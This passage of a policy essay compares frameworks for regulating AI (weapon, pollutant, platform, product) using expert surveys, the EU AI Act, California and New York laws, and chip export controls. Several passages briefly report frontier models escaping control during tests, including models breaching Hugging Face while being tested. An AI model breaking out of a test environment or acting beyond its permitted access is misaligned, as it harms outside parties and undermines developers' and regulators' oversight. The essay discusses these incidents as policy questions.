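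Experts rated companies that supply chips, cloud computing or data comparatively low on responsibility. This is compatible with the weapon comparison, even though chips are what a government would restrict, because a government can restrict an input without blaming its supplier. It can guard a uranium mine, for example, without holding the miners responsible for a war. The category also combined data suppliers with computing suppliers, and several experts objected that their roles differ.

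### Voluntary standards or mandatory rules

Two expert panels appear to contradict each other on which measures would work. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) ran a Delphi study for RAND, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, in which 24 American experts assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measure. The experts were not very hopeful about any of them, but they rated incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, as the most promising. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least promising.

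The Institute for Security and Technology, another American think tank, surveyed national security professionals for *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026). Of the 42 who answered the cybersecurity questions, 93% favoured mandatory rules to reduce cybersecurity risks from AI.

RAND chose experts in AI technology and policy, while IST's 42 panelists were specialists in cybersecurity, where banks and power companies already have to follow mandatory rules. Both panels were small. The 93% represents 39 of IST's 42 panelists, and even if the panel had been a random sample of cybersecurity experts, the true figure could have been as low as about 80%.

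The two surveys differed more in their questions than in their panels. RAND's experts judged whether each measure was desirable and feasible, and whether it would encourage developers to prevent a catastrophe. IST's experts said whether they favoured mandatory rules. An expert who wants Congress to require safety audits but is certain it never will could rate audits low on feasibility in RAND's survey and still support mandatory rules in IST's. RAND's panel did think comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, and its doubts about feasibility grew from round to round.

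Timing probably added to the difference. RAND's panel met in January and February 2025, just as President Trump revoked the previous administration's order on AI, so mandatory federal rules must have looked especially unlikely. IST published its results in September 2026, and its respondents had probably seen much more capable AI than RAND's had. The 93% was not a reaction to the recent incidents in which developers lost control of frontier models, because the survey had closed before they happened.

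Of the three explanations, the wording of the questions seems the most important, because it means the two results can both be right. RAND's result is a better guide to what an American official could achieve in 2025, while IST's is a better guide to what specialists would like that official to do. Someone could test this explanation by asking the same people both questions.

Neither result points to a single comparison. "Mandatory rules" for cybersecurity could require hospitals to keep backups, which an official who thinks of earthquakes could support. They could also require developers to test their models, which one who thinks of weapons could support, or companies to report attacks, which one who thinks of pollution could support. The favourites in RAND's survey are closer to the platform comparison, though disclosure also resembles a public inventory of pollutants. Of the 42 specialists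 in IST's survey, 88% expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains for cyber defence, but 57% expected the balance to shift towards attackers in the near term. The expected shift is a reason to start strengthening defences early, and perhaps to delay the release of models that help attackers most.

The table sets the predictions beside the results.

| | Natural hazard | Weapon | Pollutant | Platform | What experts said |
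|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Rare and very large | Catastrophic | Moderate, but adds up | Serious only for some misuse | Over 10% chance of catastrophe for 18 of 24 risks, some sudden and some gradual |
| Sources | None that anyone controls | Few makers | Many | Many users | 46% expect a few frontier developers in 2035; 54% expect dozens |
| Responsibility | Governments | Makers and governments | Whoever produces the harm | Users | Mainly developers and governments |
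| Best measures | Preparedness | Licences and limits on inputs | Charges, limits and reporting | Prosecution and voluntary standards | Disclosure and voluntary standards (RAND); mandatory rules (IST) |

The weapon comparison fits expert opinion best on responsibility and reasonably well on severity, but experts are split on the assumption that matters most for chip controls. The platform comparison fits expert opinion poorly on both severity and responsibility, yet RAND's panel preferred the kind of measures it suggests. An official could reasonably use one comparison to decide who should act and another to choose measures.

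### Who answers, who pays and how the questions are worded

O'Donovan and colleagues published their survey results in 2026 but collected the answers before AI agents were in wide use, so the opinions are older than the publication date suggests.

| Survey | Who answered | When they answered | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | October 2025 |
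| O’Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 AI researchers | June–July 2024 | March 2026 |
| Schuett and colleagues | 166 experts | August–October 2024 | August 2025 |
| Romanosky and colleagues | 24 experts on AI technology and policy | January–February 2025 | March 2026 |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 experts on AI risk | September–November 2025 | June 2026 |
| Brandt and Segal | About 360 foreign policy experts | April–June 2026 | 2026 |
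| IST | National security professionals | By mid-2026 | September 2026 |

Most people who receive such surveys don't respond. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to almost 100,000 researchers and had a response rate of 7.6%. Of the 826 invitations that Saeri and colleagues could track, 20% led to a completed survey. Other experts nominated themselves. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk are probably more worried than those who don't, and rating only their own specialism may raise their scores further. When the Delphi panel could choose three top concerns from all 24 risks, only 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity.

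Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament in which the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among such forecasters and 3% among AI experts. It is too early to say which group is better at predicting AI, but a regulator who uses the specialists' probabilities will usually choose more precaution.

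In the CFR survey, 61% of respondents aged 35 to 49 expected frontier AI to stay with a few actors, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over, the largest group. Weighting the three main age groups equally would raise the overall figure from 46% to 49%, leaving the panel almost evenly split instead of leaning slightly towards expecting dozens of developers.

The surveys are not fully independent. Elie Alhajjar, who co-wrote RAND's study, and Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author of IST's, are both among the Delphi study's many co-authors. A large number of those co-authors also served on the Delphi panel.

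Sponsors have less obvious effects. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, though it is unclear which answer a bank would have wanted. IST had support from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group. In the IST survey, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing ten million people by 2050. That figure may well be accurate, but a sponsor can influence a survey by helping decide what it asks about, without tampering with the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar complaint about Grace and colleagues, whose survey comes from an organisation focused on existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues' own paper presents the 3% as a corrective to that focus. Each team used the form of question more likely to support its view of the debate.

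Small changes in wording can greatly change survey answers. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, though an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks. In the same survey, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that people's failure to control AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. Only 47% gave at least that chance to AI causing such an outcome in any way, including through loss of control. The second gap is small enough to be random variation, but naming a cause may have made the danger easier to imagine.

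A questionnaire can also contain its own comparison. Brandt and Segal were surprised that 43% of respondents thought a binding treaty would leave frontier AI in fewer hands, and suggested that these respondents might have been reasoning from Cold War arms control. CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, the questionnaire, describes a treaty with checks "analogous to the IAEA safeguards system". That phrase appears in a later section, so it probably doesn't explain the 43%, but it could have influenced answers to the question that follows it, about how likely such a treaty is. Someone who pictures inspectors weighing plutonium may think an AI treaty is less practical than someone who pictures shared aircraft standards would.

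The Delphi study's list of risks has the same problem. One entry is called "Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality", and another describes developers competing in an AI "race". Saeri and colleagues could test the effect of this wording in a later round by giving half the panel a plainer label for the first entry, such as "unreliable information online", and comparing the scores. The division into 24 risks also affects the results. Social, economic and environmental harms have six entries, while cyberattacks, pathogens and autonomous weapons share one. If that entry had been split into three, risks that fit the weapon comparison might have filled more of the top places without any expert changing their mind.

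## Which comparisons AI laws and policies draw on

The EU, California and New York have passed AI laws, and the United States and China restrict exports, though experts still disagree about how many companies will be able to build frontier AI. The best way to sort these rules is by what they require, because their supporters' speeches can mislead. For example, a senator may warn about bioweapons and then vote for a law that only requires companies to publish a safety plan. Such a law is closer to a public inventory of toxic releases than to a licence for plutonium.

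### The EU's product-safety law

The EU's AI Act bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. They include social scoring and, since 2 December 2026, systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Act also lists high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, scoring borrowers and helping surgical robots operate safely.

The high-risk rules are based on EU law on lifts, toys and machinery, under which a maker checks its product against set requirements before selling it and then monitors how it performs. This is the consumer-product comparison from Goodman's list, and none of the four comparisons fits the rules well. The consumer-product comparison suits a hiring tool, which has a maker, a buyer and an intended use, better than a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use to test.

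Product-safety law also depends on technical standards. Those for the EU's AI Act are late, which is one reason the part of the Act that most resembles product law does not yet apply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first AI standard under the Act only in October 2026. An amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules for most high-risk uses to December 2027 and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028.

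One smaller requirement resembles pollution control. Since August 2026, companies whose systems generate text, images or sound have had to put a machine-readable mark on the output, with a grace period until 2 December for older systems. Marking output at the source makes it easier to measure how much machine-made material is circulating, though it doesn't show whether any of it is false.

### Duties for the most capable models

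The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single calculations). Like controls on chips, this threshold applies to a few makers based on how much of a scarce input they use, though perhaps not to so few for long. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for such models, the experts who led the drafting assumed that the duties would cover 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

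A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code or by other means. If it follows the code, it decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, tests the model before release and adds safeguards as the model becomes more capable. The code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. But the company itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, and it needs no licence. The security rules are also milder than those for a weapon. The code defines outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1m, which is closer to a criminal gang than to a foreign intelligence service.

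The code sets deadlines for reporting a serious incident to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model contributed to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
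| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

Giving a company longer to report a death than a stolen model makes sense if the aim is to stop harm from spreading, because a thief can copy a model very quickly. Harms typical of pollution mostly fall in the last row. The Act's own deadlines for high-risk systems are shorter for some diffuse harm, with two days to report widespread infringements compared with 15 in general, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

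Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, which Mätzler describes as less simple than their title suggests (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recall is a remedy for products such as cars and kettles, and it would not work for a model whose weights are already public.

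OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face during a test, which showed how much this system depends on companies. The Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there have been and what they have changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter objecting that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify those claims, much as weapons inspectors do.

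It is uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Companies that sign the code promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including its development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope.

### Who pays under EU law

The EU deals with compensation in a separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. Only about a third had published draft bills by June, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so some will probably be late. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, and the older rules still apply to earlier products.

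The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable regardless of fault, and according to Inside Privacy it now covers AI and other software, as well as psychological harm. This strict liability is milder than the kind American courts apply to blasting, because the victim has to show that the product was defective. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice once in a million answers, a court would have to decide whether that is as safe as people are entitled to expect, and it might well weigh risks against costs much as Learned Hand did. The directive helps victims by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof too difficult.

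Discrimination, loss of privacy and purely financial loss don't by themselves give anyone a claim under the directive, so a woman who loses an interview because of biased software would get nothing from it. The AI Liability Directive that the Commission proposed in 2022 might have helped her. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's carelessness had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of diffuse harm still depend mainly on national law and on existing rules about discrimination and data protection.

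National law could also be stricter. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) mentions national rules that make operators strictly liable for damage from genetically engineered organisms, with no need to show a defect. A country could presumably write a similar rule for frontier AI, which would be much closer to liability for nuclear accidents.

### California and New York

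California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses catastrophic risks mainly through disclosure. It covers risks such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1bn of damage. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing such risks, follow it, and tell the authorities within 24 hours about any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but allows 72 hours to report incidents. President Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025, but Zhang and colleagues point out that overriding them generally takes an act of Congress.

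Coglianese and Lazer use the term "management-based regulation" for rules that make a company follow its own plan. Requiring the company to publish the plan borrows from pollution law, although a plan is less informative than a pollution inventory. Readers can learn that a company tests whether its model helps people make pathogens, but they may not learn how often the model helps. Neither law requires permission to release a model or gives victims a new right to compensation. California's full duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500m, for which the maximum fine of $1m per violation is small.

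A rule can also take its form from one comparison and its purpose from another. Since 2023, China has required companies to register public chatbots that could influence opinion and pass a security assessment before releasing them. This looks like licensing, but Zhang and colleagues explain that a model must uphold "core socialist values" to pass, so officials are screening for unwelcome text as well as dangerous capabilities. China's emergency plan, by contrast, borrows from natural disaster management.

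### Export controls in two directions

American controls on AI chips are the clearest example of a rule that follows the weapon comparison. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send the most advanced chips to China. The controls restrict an input to AI, depend on tracking who buys it and do not provide for compensation.

US export controls on AI chips have become less like controls on uranium over time. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing such sales case by case. No government would let a company sell plutonium to a rival in exchange for a share of the revenue. If AI chips are comparable to weapons, then in Weitzman's terms the United States should have limited the quantity sold rather than put a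 price on sales.

China proposed controls of its own on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict companies that install a listed model abroad, but foreigners could still use the model through a website or an app. The draft also exempts technology already public. Until a final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

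The Chinese draft sensibly combines two comparisons. It would control possession of a model, as with a weapon, but allow ordinary use, as with a platform. But the exemption for public technology gives developers that want to avoid the controls a reason to publish their models before the list is final.

### A lawsuit to stop frontier AI

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*. Their case relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, and they cite warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

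The nonprofits seek the remedy that an official who compares AI to bombs would choose, but they rely on a law that Californians use against misleading discounts and hidden fees. Under this law, a court can order a company to stop an unfair practice but can't award damages, so the nonprofits don't have to put a dollar value on extinction. However, a private party can usually sue only if it has already lost money or property, a requirement that fits poorly with a complaint about a disaster that hasn't happened.

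The table classifies the main rules by what they require.

| Rule | Precaution | Liability | Monitoring | Closest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | Checks before sale | Fines | Maker follows the product in use | Consumer product |
| EU duties for the most capable models | Company's own tests and risk limits | Fines up to 3% of turnover | Incident reports; Commission can inspect | Weapon, in part |
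| EU Product Liability Directive | Only through fear of claims | Maker pays for harm from a defect | Courts can order disclosure | Consumer product |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Published plan that the company must follow | State fines | Incident reports | Pollutant, in part |
| US chip controls | Export licences | Penalties for illegal exports | Checks on buyers | Weapon |
| China's draft export controls | Export restrictions | Penalties for illegal exports | Registration of exports | Weapon, with platform access |

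### What American federal documents cover

Laws that attract attention may not be typical. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026, including bills that never passed. They used a language model to score how fully each document covered 24 risks and 14 sectors of the economy. A document scored 1 if it didn't mention the subject, 2 if it mentioned it briefly and 3 if it set out specific measures. They then compared the scores with how vulnerable the 272 experts in the Delphi study had rated each sector.

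For each risk and sector, the gap between the two is

gap = (*v* − 1)/4 − *s*

where *v* is the sector's vulnerability from 1 to 5, and *s* is the share of documents on that risk that also mention the sector. Experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to fraud, but only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance. With a vulnerability of 5, the gap is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. Finance had the widest gap of any sector on this measure. When Hung and colleagues also counted how detailed the documents were, finance and health care came out worst. In all, 93 documents mention finance, while 415 mention national security.

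The coverage of risks is just as uneven.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Share of those with specific measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 22% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 26% |
| Fraud and manipulation | 160 | 23% | 39% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 33% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 16% | 43% |
| Polluted information | 41 | 6% | 29% |
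| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 26% |
| Interacting AI agents | 9 | 1% | 11% |

(The appendix prints the definitions of fraud and of weapons under each other's names. If the language model used them that way round, those two rows should change places.)

Hung and colleagues observe that coverage tends to be thin where harm is complex, indirect or cumulative, or where nobody is clearly responsible. Diffuse pollution roughly fits this description. Privacy is the main exception, probably because lawmakers already had privacy law to build on.

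The collection leaves out general laws, such as those on lending, so the gaps don't show that banks are free to misuse AI. An official who favours regulating how AI is used would expect few AI-specific documents about banking and might see the low score as a success. The study also gives a failed bill the same weight as an executive order, and its vulnerability ratings share the weaknesses of the Delphi study, whose lead author also co-wrote this one. The study is most useful as a list of places to look for missing rules.

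### Other reasons a law takes its shape

An AI law can resemble the rules for another hazard even if nobody reasoned from that comparison. The EU's treaties let it harmonise rules for products sold across its single market but leave national security to the member states, so it could write a product-safety law for AI much more easily than a weapons law, whatever its officials thought AI was like. The American government already had export-control powers when it wanted to slow China's progress in AI, and Public Citizen used the law available to it.

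Politics also shapes which approach a law takes. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and allowed the state to sue over serious harm. SB 53 followed a year later with lighter duties. It relies on disclosure at least partly because the governor was willing to sign a bill of that kind. New York's governor then insisted on changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law, so the two laws aren't independent endorsements of the same approach.

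The delay to the EU's high-risk rules doesn't mean that Europeans have stopped comparing AI to machinery. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that the amendments were accompanied by talk of simplification and competitiveness, and thinks they mainly gave the EU more time. Researchers could look for comparisons in the legal texts themselves. *Human like or a tool?* (Reed, 2025) describes a plan to do this for the AI Act and a 2020 American law, but reports no results yet.

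Counting new laws also understates the influence of the platform comparison, because people who think existing law on fraud, libel and negligence is enough have no reason to propose new laws, and a legislature that does nothing leaves Section 230 in place.

Passing a rule also does not show that it works. The EU's high-risk rules do not yet apply, no court has ruled under the new product liability rules, and SB 53 is less than a year old. American chip controls have the longest record, but nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without them.

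### Where borrowed rules conflict

Weapons policy favours secrecy, whereas pollution policy favours disclosure. A developer's tests might show that its model can break into the software that runs water pumps. Publishing the full result would help attackers, but hiding it would leave the water companies exposed.

The EU code gives regulators more information than the public. Companies keep detailed records for the AI Office and, where necessary, publish summaries, from which they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. SB 53 also allows removals. Because companies make these removals themselves, they may be tempted to take out embarrassing results along with dangerous ones. It would help to treat success rates separately from methods. For example, a developer can publish how often its model broke into test systems without explaining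 how, and an inspector with the full version can check the figure. For flaws that someone can fix, security researchers have a good compromise: they warn the software's maker first and publish after a set period, often 90 days. A pathogen recipe should stay secret, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities the way a software maker fixes a flaw.

Platform immunity and strict liability conflict more directly. If a man in Ohio and a man in Spain were badly injured after following the same false advice from a chatbot, the Spaniard would not have to prove under the new European rules that the developer was careless. The American could lose his case at the start if a court treated the chatbot like a search engine under Section 230. A country can have both rules if it decides who counts as the author. European law, for example, shields websites from liability for illegal posts they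 don't know about, but makes software companies pay for harm caused by defective products. The two rules are hard to apply to a social network whose own chatbot replies to users in public, because the company is both the host and the manufacturer.

Liability can also interfere with monitoring. Regulators want to hear about every near miss, but a company that expects to be sued has a reason to write down as little as possible. Under the EU code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the facts in a report could still help a victim's lawyer, and the Product Liability Directive makes such evidence easier to obtain. Aviation has a partial solution. American pilots who promptly report their own accidental violations to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. An AI regulator could likewise waive its own fines for prompt reports without affecting victims' claims.

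### Assigning each comparison a job

Goodman's conclusion that AI law must borrow from many precedents has held up as a prediction, since the EU alone borrows from product safety, weapons control and pollution law. The conclusion is incomplete as advice, because officials also need a way to decide which precedent applies to which problem. Without one, they can end up with rules that contradict each other, or with several regulators for one harm and none for another.

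One way is to assign comparisons by stage of the supply chain, since different people can act at each stage.

| Stage | Who can act | What to borrow | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making chips | A few manufacturers and exporters | Licences and tracking | Weapon |
| Training and testing | The developer | Secure computers and outside inspection | Weapon |
| Release | The developer | Safety tests and liability for defects | Weapon and consumer product |
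| Use | Hosting companies and users | Customer checks and prosecution | Platform |
| Build-up of small harms | Developers together, under a regulator | Public counts, then charges or limits | Pollutant |
| Where the harm lands | Hospitals, power companies and governments | Backups, drills and relief funds | Natural hazard |

The developer of the model whose toxin advice worried the chemist would have to test it and fix that problem before release. The police would deal with anyone who still managed to poison people, and hospitals would stock antidotes in case the police were too late. A regulator would count the unreliable papers the model produced, without needing to treat their authors as poisoners. Each of the four officials would get part of what they wanted.

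Stages work less well for liability, which depends on whether victims can show who harmed them and whether that party could pay. Both depend on the type of harm. A patient injured by bad advice can usually identify the chatbot, so product liability is suitable. A health service misled by thousands of false papers can't tell which developer to sue, so a charge based on the total would work better. After a mass poisoning, the victims might know whom to sue but find that the company couldn't pay a hundredth of the damage. That case requires strict precautions beforehand and compulsory insurance backed by public money. A sensible mixture would therefore assign precaution mostly by stage and liability mostly by type of harm.

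A drawback is that a company such as OpenAI would face rules from several rows at once, because it trains models, runs them and sells them to the public. It could easily have to report one break-in to a cybersecurity agency, an AI regulator and a state government, each with a different deadline. A shared reporting form would solve much of this problem. Conflicts between rules are harder to resolve, and legislators should decide in advance which rule takes priority, for example by putting secrecy first for attack methods and disclosure first for rates of harm.

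Some incidents will also fall between stages. In the Hugging Face incident, the models were still being tested, but the harm was to an outside company, as it would be after a release. A law that divides the work by stage needs to put someone in charge of such cases. In Europe, the obvious candidate is the AI Office, if the Act turns out to cover tests.
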